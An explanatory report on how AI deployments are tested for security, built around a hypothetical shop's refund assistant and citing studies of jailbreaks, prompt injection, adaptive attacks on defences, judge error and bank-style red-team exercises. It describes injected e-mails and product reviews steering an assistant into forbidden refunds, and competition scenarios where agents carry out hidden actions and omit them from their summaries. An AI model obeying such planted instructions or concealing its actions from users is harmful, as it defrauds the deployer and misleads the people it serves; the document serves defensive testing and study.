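# Red teaming, penetration testing, security audits and adversarial testing of AI deployments

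## What an AI deployment is made of and what can go wrong

Adversarial testing, end-to-end red teaming, penetration testing and security auditing are four ways of checking whether an AI deployment is secure. An AI deployment is a model in use and everything around it, including prompts, data stores, tools, serving software, accounts and the people who run it. A component is a part of the deployment that testers can examine on its own, such as the model or an input filter. People often confuse the four practices, mainly because "AI red teaming" can mean either typing prompts into a chatbot or simulating an attack on a whole company.

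The model in most recent deployments is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The harm a bad answer does depends heavily on the system around the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

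### A support assistant and its parts

Take an online shop that puts an AI assistant in charge of its support inbox. The assistant reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders, answers questions and can issue refunds. The shop rents the underlying model from an AI company, reaches it over the internet and pays for each request.

Suppose a customer e-mails a shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's serving software runs the e-mail through an input filter, then searches a store of help articles, product reviews and order records for relevant passages. This step is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages and the e-mail into a single text and sends it to the model. The model may return a reply to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use the refund tool. If it returns a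 request, the serving software reads it, calls the tool and feeds the result back to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this loop as the basis of an agent, a system that carries out a task over several steps.

The model writes text and other software acts on that text, so the model never moves money itself. The table lists one simple failure for each part of the shop's assistant and sorts the failures into four kinds.

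| Part | What it does for the shop | One plain failure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes replies and requests to use tools | It promises a refund against policy to a customer who poses as the manager | Model behaviour |
| System prompt | Sets the assistant's role and the refund rules | Someone wrote a staff discount code into it, and the model repeats the code to a customer | Configuration and organisation |
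| Retrieval store | Supplies help articles, reviews and order records | A fraudster's product review contains instructions, and the model follows them | Interaction between parts |
| Tools and their permissions | Look up orders, send replies, pay refunds | The refund tool ignores its $50 limit | Ordinary software |
| Filters | Screen text on its way in and out | A filter model that stops an attack in English passes it in Portuguese | Model behaviour |
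| Serving software | Takes in e-mails, assembles prompts, calls tools | One web address skips the login check | Ordinary software |
| Accounts and keys | Let staff and programs into the shop's systems | An engineer publishes the payment key along with some code | Configuration and organisation |
| Suppliers | Provide the model, code libraries and plug-ins | The AI company swaps in a newer model, which no longer keeps to the shop's refund rules | Interaction between parts |
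| Staff | Approve large refunds, change settings, read alerts | An alert arrives on Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday | Configuration and organisation |

Others divide such systems in much the same way. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) splits a healthcare assistant into a web application, a platform that holds patient records, an "orchestrator" that plans the work and calls the tools, outside resources such as translators, and the model. The shop's list is longer because it includes suppliers and staff. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count human operators as part of the system. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI, like other software, depends on suppliers for code, but also depends on them for data and models. An attacker can offer a ready-made model with a hidden trigger, and researchers have found that such triggers can survive further training by the buyer.

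### Four kinds of failure

A model can misbehave without an attacker, for instance by inventing a returns policy. Attackers can also make it misbehave through jailbreaks or prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, often by asking it to play a character who has no such rules. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often through a document or an e-mail, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a program treats what a visitor types as a database command. The model receives the shop's rules and the customer's complaint as one run of text, so it may treat a line in the e-mail such as "this customer has approval for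 a full refund to a new card" as coming from the shop.

Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user and indirect when the attacker plants text in something the system will read later. The same malicious e-mail to the shop could be either, depending on how the shop uses its assistant. It is a direct injection if the assistant answers customers by itself, but an indirect one if a support worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's inbox.

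Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang acknowledge that a jailbreak may be the goal of an injection. The difference matters to the shop because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job, so an e-mail can obtain a false refund without asking for anything the model's developer trained it to refuse. A model that has resisted every jailbreak attempt could still issue that refund.

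Weaknesses in a model's behaviour are also hard to repair, whereas a small code change can often fix a conventional software flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have known for over a decade how to alter a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it, but have made little progress on preventing this. Testers therefore tend to describe a model's weakness as a rate. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal, so if 12 of 400 malicious e-mails produce a refund, the rate is 3%.

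The ordinary software in a support assistant can have the same flaws as software anywhere else. A web address that skips the login check exposes order records whether or not the assistant uses a model, and Sinha and colleagues stress that attackers exploit the weakest link, even if it isn't AI. A model can also open new routes to old flaws. In an example from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, a model turns a user's plain-language question into a database query, which makes SQL injection possible through the model's output.

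Some failures happen when every program works as written but people have set it up or run it badly, such as when a contractor leaves and the account stays open. Much of *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, deals with failures of this kind. It recommends logins that resist phishing, logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and one person who answers for the security of both the AI system and the organisation. The guidance is for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. A shop that rents its model over the internet has no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to protect, but the advice on accounts, logs and staff still applies. Configuration faults can be hard to tell from software bugs. If a refund tool pays out too much, it may have a bug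 that makes it ignore its limit, or nobody may have set a limit, which is a configuration fault that a different person will have to fix.

Some failures arise only from the way components interact. Suppose an injected e-mail makes the model request a refund to a stranger's card. The e-mail is polite, so it passes an input filter that screens for abuse. The refund tool confirms that the request came from the assistant, and the payment company confirms that the shop's key is valid. Every check works as designed, but the stranger still gets the money. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang think many real attacks combine weaknesses in this way. They describe one in which a document in the retrieval store contains an injection hidden by odd Unicode characters, and the model then calls a tool that has more permissions than it needs. Sinha and colleagues point out that safe components can add up to a vulnerable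 system, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls. For example, a refund tool that pays only to the original card prevents the refund attack whatever the model does.

### What the shop stands to lose, and to whom

Computer security traditionally sorts harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as the disruption of access to information or to a system. The shop loses confidentiality when the assistant tells one customer another's address. A false refund is a loss of integrity because the accounts now record a payment that nobody with authority made. If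 a flood of very long e-mails stalls the assistant, the shop loses availability and also gets a large bill, because it pays for each request.

The NIST standard also grades the possible damage under each head as low, moderate or high, and gives a system the highest grade of any type of information in it:

system grade = max(grade of type 1, grade of type 2, …), separately for each of the three heads.

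Public help articles need no confidentiality. If the retrieval store also holds order records graded moderate, the whole assistant is at least moderate. So a shop that connects its assistant to one more database may make the system more sensitive without changing the model.

It is debatable whether three categories are enough for AI. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five more: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means that a model should not exceed the user's intent, its tool permissions or the organisation's policy. The false refund fits agency control better than integrity, although integrity does cover it.

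A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven attackers, from a person who can only send prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. For the shop, one threat model might describe a customer who wants a free kettle and can only send e-mails, and another a thief who has tricked a support worker into revealing a password. A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a login check, a log or a permission limit. Controls that stop the customer may do nothing against the thief, so a claim that an assistant is "secure" is not very informative unless it specifies the attacker.

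### Four questions and four practices

The shop's owners can ask four different questions about their assistant, and a different practice answers each.

- How often does this part fail under attack? In adversarial testing, testers feed a component inputs chosen to make it fail and measure how often it does.
- What can an intruder break into within this scope? A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit vulnerabilities within an agreed scope and time.
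- Could this attacker reach this goal unnoticed? In end-to-end red teaming, a team simulates a particular attacker who pursues a goal against the whole deployment, including the people who should notice.
- Are the required controls in place and working? A security audit is an independent examination of evidence that security controls exist and work as stated criteria require.

The NSA and its partners recommend adversarial testing after any modification to the model, as well as audits and penetration tests by outside experts once the system is ready to deploy.

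Testers need permission before they attack a working system, even when its owner has requested the test. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and whom they must tell. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines the agreement as one made before the test that lets the team carry out the listed activities without asking again. The blue team is the staff who defend a system and respond to attacks on it. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* gives a second meaning of "blue team", specialists who review a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. Readers of older documents can easily confuse the two meanings.

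### How "red team" came to AI

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the phrase to as early as the 1960s, when the red team stood in for the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency used red teams to assess classified computer systems in the 1980s, and "tiger teams" did much the same work in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, red teaming spread and came to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff. The term still had this meaning when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI. In August 2023, thousands of people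 at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, at an event that the White House co-hosted as a "red team" competition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, remarked that the term now suggested prompting and had lost some of its meaning from computer security. Two months after the event, an executive order from President Biden, since rescinded, called for developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

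Official definitions preserve both meanings. NIST's *red team* entry, from the US government's security vocabulary, describes people who emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise. The AI glossary by Vassilev and colleagues requires only a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, "often adopting adversarial methods". Published work is split the same way. In a review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, covering 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component and no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement beforehand or scanning the surrounding software. Papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but by the definitions above, most of the published AI work is closer to adversarial testing of a component than to end-to-end red teaming.

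## Adversarial testing of a model or another component

Before the shop's testers can measure how often a malicious e-mail succeeds against its model, they have to choose a fixed target, meaning one version of the model with one system prompt and one group of settings. They then decide which inputs the attacker may use, how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker can see. They also need a clear success criterion, such as "the model requests a refund that the policy forbids". After that, they can run the attacks and calculate the attack success rate. The rate means little without these details, because a change to the target, the inputs or the criterion can change it substantially.

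Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formal version of this. Their threat model for jailbreaking consists of a success criterion, a distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions under which attackers work. The distribution matters because the shop wants to know how the model would handle the e-mails fraudsters will send, and a test on the 400 e-mails its testers wrote gives only an estimate of that. They also separate the success criterion from the judge, the person or program that applies the criterion to each response, because the judge can be wrong.

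The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because many published rates measure the share of an attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose testers choose 50 forbidden refunds and send ten e-mails for each. If 20 of the 500 e-mails work, each for a different refund, the success rate is 4% by e-mail and 40% by refund. Both figures are correct, so the testers have to specify which one they are reporting.

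Testers can examine an input filter in the same way, but they also have to send it genuine complaints and count how many it blocks. Otherwise, a useless filter that blocks every e-mail would score perfectly, with an attack success rate of zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four filters and found that many of the successful injections did not look obviously harmful. They think the filters could catch such text only by also blocking a lot more harmless text.

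### An automated test, step by step

People can write attacks by hand, but testers who want thousands of them usually automate the work with an attacking model, a target and a judge. For the shop, one round might go like this:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as a refund to a new card, and writes an e-mail.
2. The testing software sends the e-mail to the target and records the response.
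3. The judge, often another language model, decides whether the response meets the success criterion.
4. If it doesn't, the attacking model may revise the e-mail and try again until it runs out of tries.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an open-source framework for tests of this kind. To demonstrate it, Lempinen and colleagues automated a known jailbreak in which the user hides the purpose of a conversation over several turns. They picked 25 attack templates from the original work, which had 560 attacks, and ran them against nine recent language models. All nine were vulnerable to some degree. The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, was right in 92% of cases, so a run of 25 can be expected to include about two wrong verdicts. The framework also lets users choose how many times to repeat a test, because the same model can refuse a request once and comply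 the next time.

If an attacking model writes clumsy e-mails, the target will score well, but the score will mostly reflect the attacker's weakness. The attacker's goals can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found some that were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were fine, so answering those two isn't a failure.

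Tests give misleading results when the model tested differs from the one in use. The system prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary) used in deployment may each make the model easier or harder to fool. Testers sometimes remove the variation so that results repeat exactly, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this can hide failures that would occur in ordinary use.

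A bad judge can ruin a result. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One method translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% with a simple judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The language model judge was probably more accurate here, though the researchers had not validated it independently.

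*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges of jailbreak success with human verdicts on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly reported a success in 5.8% of the cases where people saw a failure. The first set may favor JADES because the same researchers produced the set and the judge, but JADES also came first on the other set.

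The judge from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, did worse on the second set, in a version that Mu ran on the same underlying model as most of the others. It was right 85.5% of the time. Human reviewers had marked 73 of the 330 responses as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the judge marked 85, including only 55 of those 73, so it raised 30 false alarms and missed 18 successful attacks. Because these errors partly offset each other, the judge's overall rate of about 26% is close to the reviewers' 22%, and a tester who compared only those rates would think the judge was better than it is.

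Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, with one attempt per goal:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge catches every real success and has JADES's false-alarm rate of 5.8%. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 1% + 5.8% × 99%, or about 6.7%, and most of the measured successes will be false alarms. The judge's errors may also vary from one model to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems.

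An attacking model that gets feedback from a judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. The shop can avoid much of this trouble by choosing goals that ordinary software can check. For example, software can check the shop's records to see whether the model requested a $200 refund to a stranger's card, but it is harder to check whether the assistant was rude.

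### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another e-mail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack with a 1% success rate almost always fails on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it reaches 98% after 392 attempts.

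When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a success, it is about 1%.

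A shop that has seen 300 malicious e-mails fail cannot rule out a 1% success rate, and at that rate a fraudster who sends 100 e-mails would probably get a refund. To be 95% confident that the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is below 5%, the testers would need about 5,840 trials without a single success. Automated testing can run that many, but people writing e-mails by hand probably can't.

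Nguyen and colleagues found that a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when asked again. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model from Meta. With one answer per request, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. They then asked for 100 answers to each request at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running such models. At least one answer succeeded for half of the requests according to the language-model judge, for about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers, and for all of them according to the judge that looks for refusal phrases. Some of the answers were incoherent, but a good share of the requests still seem to have succeeded through repetition alone, without any jailbreak.

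The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. An average rate of 1% could mean that every malicious e-mail works 1% of the time, or that one e-mail in a hundred always works and the others never do. If the testers send each e-mail 100 times, about 63% of the e-mails will succeed at least once in the first case, and only 1% in the second. The second case might still be worse for the shop, because a fraudster who finds an e-mail that always works can use it every day.

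*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment that illustrates how much attacks can vary in their chance of success. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and similar environments built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent doing a harmless task for its user encounters data containing an attacker's instructions. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt each and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost exactly 100%, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others.

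CAISI also recommends looking at the results for each task separately. The five tasks included sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger and stealing a user's largest files to hold them for ransom, and an average gives both the same weight. A shop might accept a 5% chance that its assistant sends an unnecessary apology but not a 0.5% chance that it sends out the customer list.

### Attackers who learn from failure

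These calculations assume that the attacker draws e-mails at random from the same pool as the testers. Real attackers can read the refusal, change the e-mail and try again, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt. They may also think of an attack outside the testers' pool. The 3/*n* bound doesn't cover such an attack, however many clean trials the testers run from that pool.

A static attack is one that testers prepare beforehand and leave unchanged, such as an entry in a public list of jailbreaks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target or its defences. CAISI compared the two on Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81%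 of the time.

To avoid measuring only how well the attacks worked on tasks they had studied, the two institutes developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks from a simulated workplace and measured the success rates on other tasks that they had set aside. The attacks also worked in three environments that they were not written for. So an attacker who knows the model may not need to know much about the company that uses it.

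Nasr and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with methods adapted to each. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, gets a score for how well it did, and keeps what seems promising for the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

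Against most of the 12 defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against the most resistant of the four filters, attacks succeeded 71% of the time.

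In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. A purely automated test can therefore miss attacks that people find, although hundreds of people competing for prizes cost much more. The comparison dates from 2025, and automated attackers may have improved since.

These attackers were stronger than many real ones. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program received the filter's confidence score for each attempt. A fraudster who e-mails a shop sees only the reply and whether the refund arrives. Information about the defence also helped somewhat. One defence runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about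 this arrangement and 95% when it had the details. Nasr and colleagues defend their assumptions as standard in security research, where the aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a shop with a $50 limit on refunds may not attract many sophisticated ones.

### Comparing one rate with another

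Two large public competitions show how hard it is to tell whether models are getting safer. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held both with support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. By this report's definitions, both were adversarial tests of models in simulated environments, though the organisers called them red teaming.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models over a month in spring 2025. The models worked as agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and the attackers tried to make them break their instructions. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and human experts could hear appeals. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every category of behaviour. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the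 time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8% respectively. These results suggest that a product review in the shop's retrieval store deserves at least as much suspicion as a customer's e-mail.

The second competition covered only indirect injections. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, for example, a marketing e-mail had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the model's actions, and a language model scored the reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude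 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The fall from 27.1% to at most 8.5% in a year doesn't show that indirect injections became far less dangerous, because the scenarios and models were different and the second group of attackers usually had to hide what they had done. The two papers also use different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Their participants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges, and dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides by user sessions, which gives 12.7% overall, but its successes come to only about 3.4% of attempts. Depending on the denominators, a reader could find a large improvement or almost none, and the data don't really support either conclusion.

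These rates also don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. In the second competition, the attackers could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a stranger usually wouldn't have. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues also found that the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants as a group were getting better or running out of ideas. This overall trend may hide large differences between participants, since a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

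Laboratory comparisons of jailbreak methods can also depend on how many attempts each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. In their own experiment, they sent plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 83%. An earlier study, using a different judge, had tested 17 elaborate jailbreaks on the same model, and the best scored 88%. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. One method first led another by 64% to 32%, then trailed it by 16% to 66% after the change. They did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact gaps may be partly due to chance.

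### Adversarial tests and benchmarks

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as using a fixed dataset to measure how well models do particular tasks, often so that people can rank the models. Some benchmarks consist of jailbreaks or injections and, like adversarial tests, produce an attack success rate. But a benchmark gives every model the same inputs, whereas an adversarial tester searches for inputs that make a particular target fail and can keep searching after many attempts have failed.

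Schwartz and colleagues note that developers may tune a model to do well on a fixed list of test items at the expense of real use, and that the items can leak into training data and inflate the scores. Attackers can also read a public list, and will look for something that isn't on it.

Adversarial tests often become benchmarks. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One try broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries broke close to 100% for most models. Old attacks can expose a weakness in a new model. If they all fail, the model may be strong, or it may have been exposed to those attacks before. For this reason, the organisers planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private.

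The shop could use both. It might keep every e-mail that has fooled its assistant and send them all again whenever the AI company changes the model. This takes little effort and would quickly show whether an old fault had returned. The e-mails should be about kettles and refunds, because a general list of requests for bomb recipes would test for something the shop's fraudsters don't want. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes the same point about a bank's chatbot. The shop would also occasionally need someone to try new attacks on the new version.

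### What a good result supports

A single confirmed successful attack proves that a component can fail in a particular way, but a test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that it can't, because the next attack might have worked. Nasr and colleagues argue that the best evidence an evaluation can provide for a defence is a strong but failed attempt to break it. A test that finds no failures is therefore stronger evidence when the testers were skilled, knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt.

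Suppose the shop's testers send 300 malicious e-mails and get no forbidden refunds. They could justifiably write: "We tested the September version of the model with our current system prompt. We drew 300 e-mails at random from a collection of known refund frauds, sent each once, and checked the log of refund requests. None succeeded, so with 95% confidence the success rate for e-mails from this collection is below about 1%." If two specialists then spent a week looking for new attacks that worked and found none, the report should add that separately and without a percentage, because their attempts were neither random nor independent.

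The result would not apply to next month's model, a rewritten system prompt or a fraudster who tries a new method. It also covers only the model, so the refund tool could still pay out too much, or the web address could still work without a login.

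## End-to-end red teaming

In end-to-end red teaming, the testers imitate a particular attacker and pursue a goal that attacker would have, such as getting $500 from the shop onto a card of their own. They may take any route that the rules of engagement allow, including routes that never touch the model, because a fraudster doesn't mind whether the money comes from tricking the model, exploiting a faulty refund tool or getting a password from a support worker. The blue team doesn't know about the exercise, so the shop also finds out whether its staff would notice a real attack and stop it.

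An exercise that lacks any of these four features tests something different. Testers who list every flaw they find may not discover which ones a thief could combine to get the money. If they may only send e-mails to the assistant, they won't learn that the support desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds upset. Staff who know which day an attack is due will read alerts that they might otherwise ignore.

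### The tests that banks undergo

Some of the most detailed public rules for red teaming come from European finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming, now in its current version, which national authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms should withstand computer failures and attacks, makes similar tests compulsory for the most important firms. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for these tests and follows TIBER-EU closely.

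DORA calls these tests "threat-led penetration testing", which is confusing because they have all four features of red teaming. The European Commission distinguishes them from conventional penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation and don't assess how a whole firm, including its people and procedures, would handle a targeted attack.

The tests are complicated and risky, so the Commission requires them only of firms where they are justified, such as systemically important banks and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. No authority will require a kettle shop to run one, but the ECB notes that a firm of any size can use TIBER-EU, and the shop could go through the same stages on a much smaller scale.

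### Planning

A bank first appoints a control team, a few senior people who run the test and keep it secret. The only others who know about it are the bank's management body, the testers, the supervising authority and an outside threat-intelligence firm, and where possible they all refer to it by a code name. The European Commission reasons that security staff who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The bank chooses which of its important functions to test, and the plan lists "flags", which are specific objectives the testers try to reach in the systems behind those functions.

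At the shop, the owner and the head of operations could form the control team. They might define the flag as getting $500 in refunds onto a card that the testers hold, without anyone at the shop blocking the card within 48 hours. The shop can afford to lose the money for a few days, and the time limit means the exercise also tests the blue team's response.

The rules of engagement might let the testers email the assistant, post product reviews and phone staff under a false name, but forbid them to open real customers' records or threaten anyone. The ECB recommends a legal analysis before testers take steps such as collecting employees' passwords or sending someone into a building under a pretext. The shop should also consult its suppliers, since its model belongs to an AI company and its refunds go through a payment company. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI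 companies often don't protect people who do security research in good faith. If nobody has asked the AI company, it may mistake the testers for criminals and suspend the shop's account.

The bank's threat-intelligence firm then works out who might attack and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The control team's leader selects at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals, which must cover different attackers. At most one scenario can be based on a speculative threat rather than a known one. The threat research keeps testers from wasting time on attacks that no real attacker would bother with. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams often skip this research. They mention that jailbreak research has been criticized for ignoring easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search.

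The shop could do much of this research by reading its own records of refund fraud. One scenario might feature a fraudster who has bought from the shop before, has $200 to spend and knows roughly how the assistant replies. Another might feature a former contractor whose account still works. The speculative scenario could feature a gang that plants instructions in product reviews across many shops at once.

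### The attack

The European Commission describes a sequence in which testers gather information about the target, prepare their tools, launch the attack, exploit computers or staff, move on to more valuable systems and reach the flag. At the shop, the testers playing the fraudster might first e-mail ordinary complaints to see how the assistant responds. They then post a review that contains hidden instructions. The model reads it and requests a refund to a new card, but the refund tool pays only to the card stored in the customer's account. Although that request would count as a success in an adversarial test of the model, the red team still hasn't obtained any money.

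One of the testers calls the support desk, poses as a customer who has lost access to her email, and persuades a worker to change the email address on her account. The control team created this account for the test, with ten past orders in it. The testers reset the password, replace the stored card with their own, and complain that ten kettles arrived cracked. The assistant refunds $50 for each, as its instructions allow. The payment system raises an alert after the fifth refund, at 7 p.m. on Friday, but nobody reads it until Monday morning. By then the testers have had the money for more than 48 hours, so they have reached the flag.

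If the support worker had refused, the control team could have given the testers access to the account so they could try the later steps. The rules for banks call this a "leg-up" and allow it when the testers can't continue alone and have no reasonable alternative. Leg-ups partly make up for the testers' deadline, which criminals don't have. They also change what the result proves, so the testers have to record them. A refund obtained with a leg-up would show that the shop's later defences fail, but not that a stranger could reach them.

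The control team also needs to know when somebody notices the attack. If the support worker becomes suspicious and wants to call the police, for example, someone who knows about the test has to stop the call, if possible without revealing the test. A bank's control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the authority approves it. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team may continue together, for instance by "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume.

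Because the tests run on live systems, they can crash a service or damage data. The Commission requires testers to remove any malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. The shop's testers would also have to delete the review they planted from the retrieval store, because otherwise the assistant could keep reading its instructions after the test.

The shop has learned that one route to the money exists and that the blue team missed an attack on one weekend, but not how often such an attack would succeed. A different worker might have refused the caller, and on a Wednesday somebody might have read the alert within minutes. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked the right skills or tools. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank whose red team carries lockpicks. The lockpicks help to test the doors, but may make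 employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to deceive them. If the team's tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the bank may get a false sense of security.

### The review with the defenders

Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it. A bank's testers then have four weeks to deliver their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must write its own report, and both sides must go through the attack together, comparing what each did. They also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, in which attackers and defenders cooperate to examine weaknesses or try things the testers didn't get to.

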